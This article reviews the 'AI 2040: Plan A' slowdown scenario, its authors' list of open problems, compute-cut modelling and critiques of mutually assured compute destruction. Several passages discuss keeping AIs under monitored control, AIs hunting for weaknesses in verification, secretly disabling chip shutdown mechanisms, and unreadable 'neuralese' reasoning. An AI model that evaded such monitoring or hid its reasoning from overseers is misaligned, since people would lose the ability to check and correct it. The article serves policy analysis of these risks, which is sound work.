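# What remains to be worked out in AI 2040: Plan A, according to its authors

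## What Plan A proposes and what its authors left open

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a policy scenario about slowing the development of artificial intelligence. The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit research group, published it on 9 July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, until 2040. One day after publication, Thomas Larsen, the lead author, posted a list of problems that the team had not solved and wanted others to work on.

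The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and called for more openness from the top AI companies when he left. Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and has done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The other authors are Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. In *What Is AI 2040?*, a long summary for business readers, Hamamoto (2026) reports that Larsen had the final say on content, Dean led the work on verification and economics, and Halstead modelled secret AI projects.

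In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a forecast in which companies automate AI research and race one another towards either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* answers one strong complaint about that forecast, which Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, that the group never said what anyone should do about it.

### A recommendation in the form of a story

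The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that governments adopt Plan A, though its authors think adoption is unlikely (3 to 15 per cent, in Hamamoto's account). The front page calls the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but the half of the text set after adoption is the authors' prediction of what would follow.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while every other country behaves as it plausibly would, including by cheating. The authors partly agree that no American president would do this, so that objection carries little weight. The economic growth is a forecast, so it would be a serious objection if the economy could not grow by half in a single year, as it does in the scenario's 2032. Mowshowitz notes that many readers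 struggled to tell the forecasts from the premise about America's choices.

Plan A takes the form of a story because of a test its authors call scenario scrutiny, which involves trying to write a detailed, plausible account of a world in which a policy succeeds. They argue that most AI policies fail this test or turn out to have side effects that their supporters had not mentioned. Much of Larsen's list consists of places where the team applied the test to its own plan and ran short of time or expertise.

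### From the deal to superintelligence

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips. Plan A measures it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Training produces a model, and inference means running a finished one, for instance to answer a customer's question. The finished model is a large set of numbers, called its weights, which a thief can copy like any other file.

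*AI 2040: Plan A* aims above all to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over most AI research, each generation speeds up work on the next, and progress becomes too fast for the people in charge to control. The AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* puts superintelligence at 2030 if nobody intervenes. It comes slightly later in the branch of the scenario where everyone keeps racing. According to Hamamoto's summary, AI automates coding in early 2030, when research is already moving at five times its present speed, and superintelligence arrives in early 2031, when research is moving ten thousand times faster than now.

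In the recommended branch, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 American election, and in 2029 the new president proposes a joint slowdown to China. China accepts because its leaders share America's worries about unemployment, unrest and rogue AI, and also fear they are losing the AI race. An enforced tie, as Astral Codex Ten puts it, would favour them.

Neither government trusts the other, so the first year of the deal relies on crude measures that are easy to check. In Hamamoto's account, owners of large data centres and their suppliers first publicly declare what they have bought and sold, beginning with purchases above 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about $100 million. Analysts from many countries review the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites. By the end of 2029, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI compute. In the meantime,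 all new training stops, but existing models keep running. Each side installs devices in the other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training anything new, which is called inference-only verification.

Most other countries join by the end of the year, and the resulting group, the Consortium, decides which AI work its members may do. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo describes a system in which each country regulates its own companies and everybody can check what the others are doing, so the Consortium is not a world regulator.

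Training resumes in January 2030, under four principles.

Plan A's first principle is to buy time by slowing down whenever confidence in safety requires it. The second is total research transparency, which means companies must make their AI research public. Kokotajlo summarizes this in Axios' *First look* (2026) as being open about "everything but the model weights." What customers type into a chatbot also stays private. The third principle is to spread AI widely. This more or less follows from the first two, because if the leaders go slowly and publish their methods, dozens of companies in many countries will catch up.

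The fourth principle, reversibility, is meant to address a problem that the others create. Chip factories keep working during a slowdown, so the world builds up a compute overhang, meaning computing power that the rules bar from AI research but that could quickly be turned to it if the rules failed. Kokotajlo tells Rodriguez and Cox that a race that restarted after the deal broke down might use ten or even a hundred times as much compute as the race the deal had stopped. Plan A therefore has the Consortium hold back new algorithms and rely mainly on larger training runs for progress, because a data centre can be switched off but a published algorithm can't be withdrawn. It also has the two powers adopt mutually assured compute destruction, in which each can disable or destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapses.

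Plan A has compute growing quickly during what the authors call a slowdown. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Hamamoto reports that the first inspections reach down to companies holding 0.001 per cent of the world's compute, about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of some 280 million at the start of the deal. By 2034 the scenario has 60 billion, an increase of roughly two hundredfold in about five years.

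In 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops raising the limit on AI capabilities. Researchers spend the following years on alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals and behaviour to match what people want. Until they solve it, safety depends on control. Operators keep the AIs inside guarded data centres, have models from rival companies monitor them, and pay red teams to try to break these safeguards. Around 2040, once the best systems are trusted enough, regulators relax the limits to allow a careful advance to superintelligence.

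The authors don't treat 2040 as a fixed date. Alexander says it is there for narrative flow, and that if trustworthy AIs asked to have until 2100, they should get it. Kokotajlo says the pause can continue as long as alignment remains unsolved.

The scenario also sketches four other courses that the United States could take in 2029:

- Plan B: sabotage China's AI programme and spend the lead this gains on safety.
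- Plan C: the leading American company uses up some of its lead on safety, without a deal.
- Plan D: companies race at nearly full speed and give safety a small share of their resources.
- Plan S: halt all progress in frontier AI, for at least a few years.

### Larsen's list

The AI Futures Project published *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* on 10 July 2026. In it, Larsen sorts the open problems into six groups without ranking them. He is frank about how little the team knows about some of these groups, though more so for some than for others.

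Larsen begins with rival scenarios. Many people have proposed other ways through the intelligence explosion, but Larsen thinks nobody has publicly worked one out as a scenario in nearly as much depth as Plan A, so nobody can compare the trade-offs properly. He names four candidates that might compete with it: Plan S; a plan that starts with American regulation and turns to a treaty later; a treaty limiting the number of chips each country holds or buys; and a single international project, a "CERN for AI", with every other developer kept well behind. He would also like to see variants of Plan A that change one large assumption, and scenarios for worse plans that governments might find easier to carry out.

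In the *AI 2040* scenario, the AI Futures Project puts the international deal before any serious domestic regulation. Its later *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, says the reverse order may be good and offers four tentative ways for the United States to slow its own companies. The team spent most of a week on these proposals and says none is as polished as *AI 2040*.

The second group concerns covert projects, which are secret AI programmes that break the deal. These were difficult to analyse because team members had different intuitions about them. The team is still very unsure, though Larsen thinks more effort would improve the analysis a good deal. He asks what governments or companies could do now to make such projects less viable. He also asks how much a violator could gain through distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and how much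 cutting research compute slows AI progress.

In the scenario, training resumes in January 2030 because the Consortium quickly becomes confident that its members can protect their weights from thieves. Larsen says the date could slip without harming the plan, but he is less willing to give up the assumption that the parties will eventually agree on whether theft is possible. If they never did, the pause would have no agreed end, and Plan A would start to look a lot like Plan S.

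He says he lacks expertise in American governance because it is a social and political subject and his team knows AI better. He wants a design for a regulator that reasons well, resists capture by industry, and that people already in power would have some reason to set up. He also wants ideas for making government work better, from easier hiring of technical staff to constitutional amendments.

The verification group is the shortest and most practical. Larsen asks people to build the equipment for inference-only checks, and some of that work is already under way. Larsen also asks them to speed up the development of lie detectors and of audits that reveal no private data, both of which could expose cheating.

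On economics, the team had time only for what Larsen calls "a relatively scrappy model", and none of them is an economist. He attributes the lack of a better model to a split in the field. Mainstream economists expect growth to continue at around 3 per cent a year, while he expects AI to make it explosive, and few people have studied explosive growth carefully. He asks for a better model of growth, an estimate of how fast robots could multiply, and an account of what would happen to AI companies under Plans A, S and D.

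The last group lists eight unresolved issues. Some are policy details, such as the exact rules for limiting persuasion by AI, or how to cap robot production when robots have no natural unit of performance. Others are much bigger, such as whether the two powers should ban AI superweapons. Another big issue is "deal decline", the team's name for the agreement collapsing or seriously weakening over time. Most of the other seven issues hardly matter if the deal is likely to fail within a few years.

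Larsen warns that many of the questions on the list are relevant only in a world that has already slowed the intelligence explosion massively, but he does not say which. A plan for spending $100 trillion on defence in the mid-2030s is plainly one of them, since no such budget exists without the deal and the growth that follows it. The verification equipment matters sooner, because the two governments would need it in the first year, and so do measures against covert projects that somebody could take today. Research into how software progress depends on large experiments would be useful with or without a treaty. Even someone who doubts the deal will happen has reason to work on these questions.

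At the end of the post, Larsen writes that the team is considering fairly large cash prizes for useful follow-up research, including progress on any of the ideas in the post. He asks anyone making a serious attempt at this work to get in touch, and says the team will do some of it itself. Hamamoto's log of the team's output up to 29 October 2026 includes no prize, though it includes the August proposals, a revised forecast, a one-page summary for policymakers and Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

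| Group | What Larsen wants worked out | What the team has so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rival scenarios | Full stories for Plan S, a domestic-first plan, chip limits and a "CERN for AI"; variants of Plan A; easier but worse plans | Short branches for Plans B, C, D and S |
| Covert projects | Steps to take now; whether weight theft is preventable; gains from distillation; how far less compute slows research | A best-guess model, with disagreement inside the team |
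| US governance | A regulator that resists capture; a government that works better under pressure | A brief proposal for a regulator |
| Verification | Equipment for inference-only checks; private auditing; lie detectors | A verification plan, with some equipment in progress |
| Economics | A better growth model; robot doubling times; the AI industry under Plans A, S and D | A rough model by non-economists |
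| Other details: society and defence | Rules on AI persuasion; AI tools for public reasoning; the $100 trillion defence plan; AI weapons | Outline proposals |
| Other details: growth and research | A cap on robots; how software progress depends on large experiments | A cap-and-trade scheme that suits chips better than robots |
| Other details: politics | How likely the deal is to decay; how China's leaders would see it; versions that are easier to pass | A first analysis of deal decline |

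## How much less computing power would slow AI research

Plan A mainly holds back software progress while the world's total compute keeps growing, but it also bars much of that compute from AI research. Some rival plans would limit the chips themselves. Chip treaties, limits on training runs and searches for hidden data centres all depend on developers making slower progress when they have less compute, and their value depends on how much slower. If a tenfold cut only halved the speed of research, a treaty that took away nine-tenths of everyone's research chips would stretch a one-year intelligence explosion to two years, and a secret project with a tenth of the legal compute would be a serious competitor. If the same cut made research ten times slower, the intelligence explosion would take ten years and the secret project would fall too far behind to compete.

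Larsen's post puts the figure between those extremes. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make the intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8. Larsen calls compute governance the primary lever for slowing AI, so an error in this figure would carry over into the estimate for every policy that restricts compute.

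### From one number to a formula

The post gives a figure only for a tenfold cut. The simplest way to extend it to other cuts is a power law:

slowdown = (compute cut)^a, where a = log₁₀(6) ≈ 0.78

An exponent of 1 would mean that research slows in proportion to compute, and an exponent of 0 would mean that compute makes no difference. The team's interval corresponds to exponents from about 0.54 to 0.90.

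| Cut in research compute | Slowdown, low end | Slowdown, best guess | Slowdown, high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 30 times | 6 | 14 | 22 |
| 100 times | 12 | 36 | 64 |

A hundredfold cut amounts to two tenfold cuts in a row, so the slowdown is 6 × 6 = 36, and an intelligence explosion that would have taken one year takes 36. Extending the estimate this far is an assumption. The second tenfold cut might hurt more than the first, because some experiments become impossible, or it might hurt less, because researchers adapt. Tom Davidson makes the same kind of extension in the other direction in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, with a factor of five instead of six, to work out how fast an intelligence explosion would go if the deal broke down after compute had grown. (Forethought is a research nonprofit that studies the transition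 to advanced AI.)

### The model behind the estimate

The figure comes from a modified version of the model in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In this model, a company divides its research compute among running experiments, running AI researchers and training its best models. Experiments lead to better software, which gets more capability out of each unit of training compute. The company learns more from each experiment if it has better "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and interpreting the results.

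AI takes over coding first, and later surpasses the best human researchers in research taste. Automated coding alone stops helping fairly soon, because the company runs out of compute to test what its AIs write. With the team's usual settings, even unlimited coding labour would raise research effort only about 15-fold. Any further acceleration has to come from better taste or more chips.

Now suppose the company loses nine-tenths of its research compute, spread evenly over the three uses. It keeps the models it already has, but new training adds capability at a tenth of the old rate, so at first progress is ten times slower. Software research continues at a reduced pace, and each improvement makes the remaining compute go further. Progress therefore recovers somewhat, until capability is growing as fast as software efficiency. Solving the equations for that point gives the exponent in the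 power law:

a = (e + b) / (1 + b)

Here e measures how strongly research effort depends on compute, so that a tenfold cut in compute divides research effort by 10^e. b measures how fast ideas get harder to find: each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the effort needed to keep up the same rate of improvement by 2^b. If ideas never got harder to find, the slowdown would equal the drop in research effort. If they got harder to find very quickly, the slowdown would approach the full factor of ten, because the company with less compute would have to make up for its missing chips with extra software improvements that were nearly impossible to achieve.

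The team's surveys and interviews suggest that a tenfold increase in experiment compute currently raises research effort about 2.5 times. With b set to 1 for illustration, the slowdown from a tenfold cut is the square root of 10 × 2.5, or 5. Experiments become a tighter constraint during an intelligence explosion, when labour is plentiful. Under the model's default settings, a tenfold cut to a company limited entirely by experiments divides its research effort by about 4.5, and the same calculation gives a slowdown of 6.7.

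Larsen says most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress. That rate matters because researchers have to infer b from how much software has improved for a given increase in research effort. If software is improving faster than people think, ideas are easier to find and a compute cut delays progress less.

The modelling is careful, but the AI Futures Project says that only some of the parameter values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on the speed of an intelligence explosion than on when AI will automate coding, and the six-times figure is about speed. The model also has known omissions, which could make the effect of the cut weaker or stronger. A company short of chips could move to research that needs fewer experiments, which would weaken the effect. It might also have to train a new kind of AI model from scratch,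 which would strengthen the effect. The forecast leaves this out because it treats all training as one continuous run.

Freezing compute is milder than cutting it, and the timing matters more. Using Kokotajlo's parameters, the team found that stopping the growth of compute at the start of 2027 would delay full automation of coding from 2030 to 2039. Stopping it at the start of 2029 would delay full automation only until March 2031, because the company would already own most of the chips it needs to automate coding. Getting from there to superintelligence, however, would take four years instead of one and a third.

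*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It measures progress by "time horizon", the length of the tasks an AI can complete. Under its theory, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon. The evidence is limited for a claim about the whole industry, because it comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within those families, models trained with more compute had longer time horizons, in the way the theory predicts.

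### Whether AI researchers can make up for missing chips

Economists would use the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour to measure how easily one can replace the other. Above 1, the two are substitutes, and a growing workforce of AI researchers could keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. Below 1, they are complements, and at 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

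In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at frontier AI companies. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity was about zero. They had limited data on research compute and wages, so the answer depends heavily on which model one finds more believable.

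Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what would happen if AI research resembled American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.7 by one estimate. Software progress could then never go more than six times faster than today, however many AI researchers a company had. (This ceiling on acceleration is unrelated to Larsen's six.) The AI Futures Model's median elasticity is about 0.87, which permits more acceleration. I know of no strong reason to expect AI labs to resemble manufacturers, and small changes in the elasticity move the ceiling a lot.

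AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected something in between. They said that the time experiments take to run would hold back progress even with abundant AI labour. But they also thought automated researchers could learn much more from the same compute by fixing subtle bugs, stopping hopeless runs early and testing ideas at smaller scale. Their guesses for the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times.

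Cutting compute would slow AI research even if labour substitutes well for experiments, because AI researchers run on chips too. A project that loses nine-tenths of its compute can run fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models when AI labour can replace human labour, leaves a full account of these different roles of compute to future research.

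### Where better algorithms come from

Larsen also asks how much software progress would slow if regulators limited only large experiments. The answer matters to Plan A because the Consortium tries to slow algorithmic progress while training runs grow. Larsen says that if limits on large experiments don't work, the plan may need another method, such as limiting compute overall.

The best evidence that scale matters comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with individual innovations removed and measured how much extra compute each model needed to reach the same performance. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor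 of ten.

They then trained models of up to 29 million parameters to compare the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolated that its advantage would be 352 times at the training budgets of 2023. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, adds another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale. On this reading, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from a couple of ideas whose benefits grew each year as companies bought more chips.

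That is a long extrapolation from very small models. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might narrow the gap between the two designs, and their total of 3,360 times is still below 22,000. But the gap widened with scale in their experiments, and this finding matters most for Larsen's question.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) seems to point the other way, concluding that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 for pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and estimated the compute behind the original research for each. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips, or under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

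The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett counts innovations, and half of the innovations need not account for half of the progress. His catalogue includes the Transformer, whose inventors used a machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. A cap on large experiments would not have prevented that invention, but it would have kept anyone from getting most of the benefit and might have delayed the discovery that the benefit was so large.

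Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate how much compute companies used. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount required grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might well slow research.

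In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models that paired model designs and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Plan A's authors, pointed out that automated researchers could make this kind of improvement by trying different data and seeing what works. If much of that testing can happen at small scale, limits on large experiments would not restrict it. Patel and Han caution that careful selection of data may matter less for large models, and that their runs were too small to show many of the gains from better designs.

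### Algorithms that help only large projects

Some algorithms work well in a huge data centre but hardly help in a small one. Under total research transparency, the staff of a secret project could read about these algorithms, but only the legal projects would have enough compute to benefit. Larsen therefore wants to know how to encourage this "scale-dependent" progress. Forethought also favours it in its critique of Plan A, and suggests that legal projects design their software and hardware together, so that the best software runs very inefficiently on a secret project's chips.

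Scale dependence reduces what a secret project can take from published research, but does not eliminate it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77 times with 2017 budgets and 352 times with 2023 budgets. A project limited to the smaller scale would have missed much of that advantage, but would still have gained a great deal from the Transformer.

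Scale-dependent algorithms look unremarkable in small tests, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some would make a small model worse. Finding them takes large experiments, which the Consortium might restrict. Barnett thinks strong caps could plausibly push researchers towards innovations that need little compute to develop and that suit systems needing little compute to train, which are the innovations a secret project would want. A blanket limit on large experiments could therefore slow software progress while making the remaining progress more dangerous to publish. A regulator that wanted scale-dependent algorithms would have to permit some large experiments under supervision.

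Some critics of Plan A worry that researchers working with toy models will find a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The team considers this unlikely because people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. That is reasonable evidence about the past rate of such discoveries, but weaker evidence about a decade in which millions of capable AIs could join the search.

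### Measurements that would narrow the range

A better estimate of the current rate of software progress would help most. Epoch AI fairly calls software progress *The least understood driver of AI progress* in the title of its work on the subject. Patel and Han cite an estimate that pretraining software improves threefold each year, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. In most simulations in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035.

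Three estimates put the halving time for the compute or cost needed to reach a given result at six to eight months, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that they measure different things, because two concern training and the third concerns running finished models. The choice of baseline can also change the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues show that one sequence of models improves by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs but does not improve when compared with ordinary Transformers. A useful measurement would fix the baseline and report the gain at several training budgets, including some near the frontier. Patel and Han suggest repeating their experiment at larger scales, which would be a good start.

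The effect of experiment compute on research effort needs direct evidence too, because the team got its value by polling AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure how well labour substitutes for compute. A company could run its own version by giving comparable research teams different compute budgets and comparing their discoveries. Barnett proposes interviewing researchers about how much compute goes into experiments that never reach a published paper, and matching the cost of each innovation to the size of the gain it produced.

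Nearly all of this evidence concerns pretraining, but Patel and Han note that much of the progress of the last two years has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. Nobody has published a comparable breakdown of where the gains from reinforcement learning come from or how they change with scale. The companies hold most of the relevant records, so it would help if they regularly disclosed how they divide their compute between research and other uses.

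## Whether to hold back algorithms or computing power

Plan A lets compute grow for ten years after it pauses most software progress. That growth should speed up AI research if having less compute would slow it. In his critique for Forethought, Tom Davidson calls the resulting compute overhang "dry tinder" because it would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal broke down.

### How fast the race would restart

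Davidson starts from a supplement to the scenario. In it, the world's compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. Compute therefore grows roughly 100-fold by the start of 2033 and nearly 100-fold again by 2040, if growth from 2034 averages about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year.

He then assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. Two such increases by 2033 make it 5 × 5 = 25 times faster, and four by 2040 make it 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which he rounds to 600. An intelligence explosion that would have lasted a year would last two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

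Davidson attributes the factor of five to the AI Futures Project, but Larsen's post for the project gives six. The difference grows as it compounds four times. The table applies Davidson's method to both figures and to the two ends of Larsen's interval.

| Speed-up per tenfold increase in compute | Speed-up in 2033 | Speed-up in 2040 | A one-year explosion would take, in 2033 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
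| 3.5 (Larsen, low end) | 12 | 150 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 (Davidson) | 25 | 625 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 (Larsen, best guess) | 36 | 1,296 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 (Larsen, high end) | 64 | 4,096 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The figures for 2040 are hard to take literally. Some experiments take days to run however many chips a company has, so AIs could fit a year of research into an afternoon only if they found a way around every such delay. Compute may also grow less than Davidson calculates. In Hamamoto's summary of the scenario, it rises about 200-fold by 2034, which would reduce Davidson's figure of 600 to roughly 300. But the objection doesn't depend on numbers this large, because an intelligence explosion that took a month would still be over before most governments had agreed on a response.

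The overhang includes algorithms as well as compute. The algorithms that the Consortium bans stay public, so a government that breaks the deal can implement all of them at once and gain a large advantage almost immediately. More companies and countries also become able to break the deal as they catch up. Davidson fears that one secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, and that a government that suspects a rival of trying this will be tempted to try it first.

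How much this counts against Plan A depends on what would happen without it. Davidson says that if an ordinary intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can hardly make things worse. In Davidson's other case, the risk of extinction is only 10 per cent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented a software-driven explosion altogether. Plan A would then supply the missing compute, and if the deal collapsed, the result could be the explosion it was meant to prevent.

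### Mutually assured compute destruction

Davidson raised the problem in feedback on the team's draft, and Mowshowitz lists mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) among the team's answers to it. Under MACD, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can easily strike them, and China puts its own in Canada. American chips also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips need the same from America. If either government catches the other breaking the deal, it stops sending the messages and destroys the other's data centres.

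Each country also keeps some chips in "cold storage", beyond its rival's reach, in line with what it owned before the deal. If MACD works, a broken deal therefore returns the world to roughly its 2030 level of compute. The race restarts with better algorithms than in 2030, but without the hundredfold or ten-thousandfold increase in compute.

MACD resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an earlier proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) under which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI. That proposal needs no treaty, and the attacker can hope to keep its own data centres. People in the United States already discuss such attacks outside any deal, and *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a former official's call for the country to begin preparing drills in response to China's AI development.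 Under Plan A, both governments would instead agree in advance on what justifies an attack, and put the targets where the attacker can reach them.

Moving the data centres raises political problems. Kyle Corbitt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, can't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres, especially if Canada is chosen because America could easily hit data centres there. Mowshowitz thinks this is not an especially hard part of the plan if the economics work. A more lasting difficulty is that the data centres would be exposed in every quarrel, even those unrelated to AI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

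### Catching and stopping a violator in time

Davidson doubts that inspectors could detect a violation quickly and reliably enough. A government planning to cheat would first corrupt the monitoring equipment, then start an intelligence explosion in secret and keep copying the new weights and research findings somewhere safe. If the rival took several days to notice, destroying the data centres might come too late, because the cheating government would begin the next race with a decisive lead.

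Some of Plan A's other safeguards would help. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres with network links so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and with guards who search everyone who enters or leaves. If the rival's inspectors control those links, a country that cheats would probably lose the weights along with the data centre. Research findings are harder to contain, since a researcher can leave with the main idea of a new algorithm in their head.

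By the mid-2030s, a cheat could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests that all developers train their AIs to refuse such work. He admits this is awkward, because the people strengthening the monitoring need AIs to look for the same weaknesses.

Even if the rival is warned promptly, it has to destroy the data centres before their owner can protect them. Davidson imagines a government that secretly disables the shutdown mechanism on its chips, then disrupts its rival's military and flies in troops to defend the data centres. He proposes keeping each country's armed forces out of the whole region around its own data centres.

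This gets harder with more than two leading powers. In Davidson's example, Europe catches up and might put some data centres within China's reach and some within America's. The United States could then stop a European violation only with China's help, and could do nothing if China and Europe cheated together. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is more favourable to MACD in the reactions that Mowshowitz collects. He likes that it would let any one of two to five powers trigger a "global compute winter", because no power could shut down its enemies' AI while sparing its own. But this works only if every power can reach all the others' data centres, and Davidson's example shows how hard that would be to arrange.

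### Choosing to destroy

Davidson worries most that a government would detect a violation, have the means to respond, and decide not to. Nuclear deterrence works because America knows that Russia would answer a nuclear attack with one of its own. With data centres, the same threat of retaliation would protect a country that cheats. If America committed the violation, China would not destroy America's data centres, because America would then destroy China's.

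If the United States broke the deal and China retaliated, both countries would lose their data centres, and China's citizens and companies would suffer immediately. If China joined the race instead, it would keep everything it has built. Retaliation would also leave China further behind. In the scenario's 2040, America has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent, but the chips in cold storage are divided according to their shares before the deal, 80 per cent to 8 per cent. MACD would therefore turn a nearly twofold American lead into a tenfold one.

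The same numbers make MACD a stronger threat against China than against the United States. An American president who caught China cheating could retaliate and end up further ahead. China's leaders would have good reason to fear that a president might do this on a pretext, so they would be reluctant to put their data centres in Canada.

A government would also have to destroy more than data centres. If the chip factories survived, the cheat could soon rebuild the data centres, and billions of robots could rebuild the factories. Plan A therefore confines the factories and robots to special economic zones that the rival can easily hit. By the late 2030s, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and that the pressure against MACD would be far greater.

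So the threat is credible only while both governments firmly believe that a fast intelligence explosion would be worse than losing most of their economies. New leaders may not believe this, and a few days of hesitation could let the violator succeed.

The choice is easier than Davidson's two options suggest, because China could withhold the "continue" messages for a day while it investigated a warning. This would lose a day's computing but destroy nothing. If the American chips stopped, the danger would be over for the moment. If they kept running, China would know that somebody had tampered with them and would have a much stronger case for an attack. Factories and robots would need a similar switch for this to work across the whole economy.

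Davidson suggests taking the decision away from people as the overhang grows, by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation. This would prevent hesitation, but people would lose their last chance to notice a false alarm. If two sides each had such a system, with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per year, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 18 per cent. Governments would also have to trust AIs with this decision during the same years when Plan A keeps AIs under guard because nobody is sure they are trustworthy.

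### Growing through software instead

Davidson proposes instead to ban the construction of new data centres and chip factories, then let AI improve slowly through better software. The overhang would never build up, so if the deal broke down, the race would run at closer to its original speed. Pausing would also be easier, because no government would have to fear that a rival could reach superintelligence within a week.

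The main drawback of holding back computing power is that AI may become harder to align. With plenty of compute, developers can use very large models that reason in ordinary written language, which people can read and check. With little compute, they would need smaller, more efficient models, which might reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read. Davidson calls this "a big deal", but answers that somebody will have to learn to align such systems eventually. Under Plan A, highly capable AIs with readable reasoning would do that work, whereas under his alternative weaker AIs would have to do it, but with less danger if the deal broke down. He accepts that aligned AIs might instead enforce a permanent ban on neuralese, though he worries that such a ban would be unstable.

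The other drawback of limiting compute instead of algorithms is that software leaks. Larsen's reply to people who prefer a limit on compute is that Plan A lets compute grow because algorithms spread to secret projects and compute does not. The team expects inspectors to find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. If a secret project controlled all the rest and could not get more, the legal projects would start with about 66 times as much compute, and with about 6,600 times as much after the 100-fold growth to 2033. Under a cap, the ratio would stay at 66, and every published improvement in software would make the hidden chips more useful.

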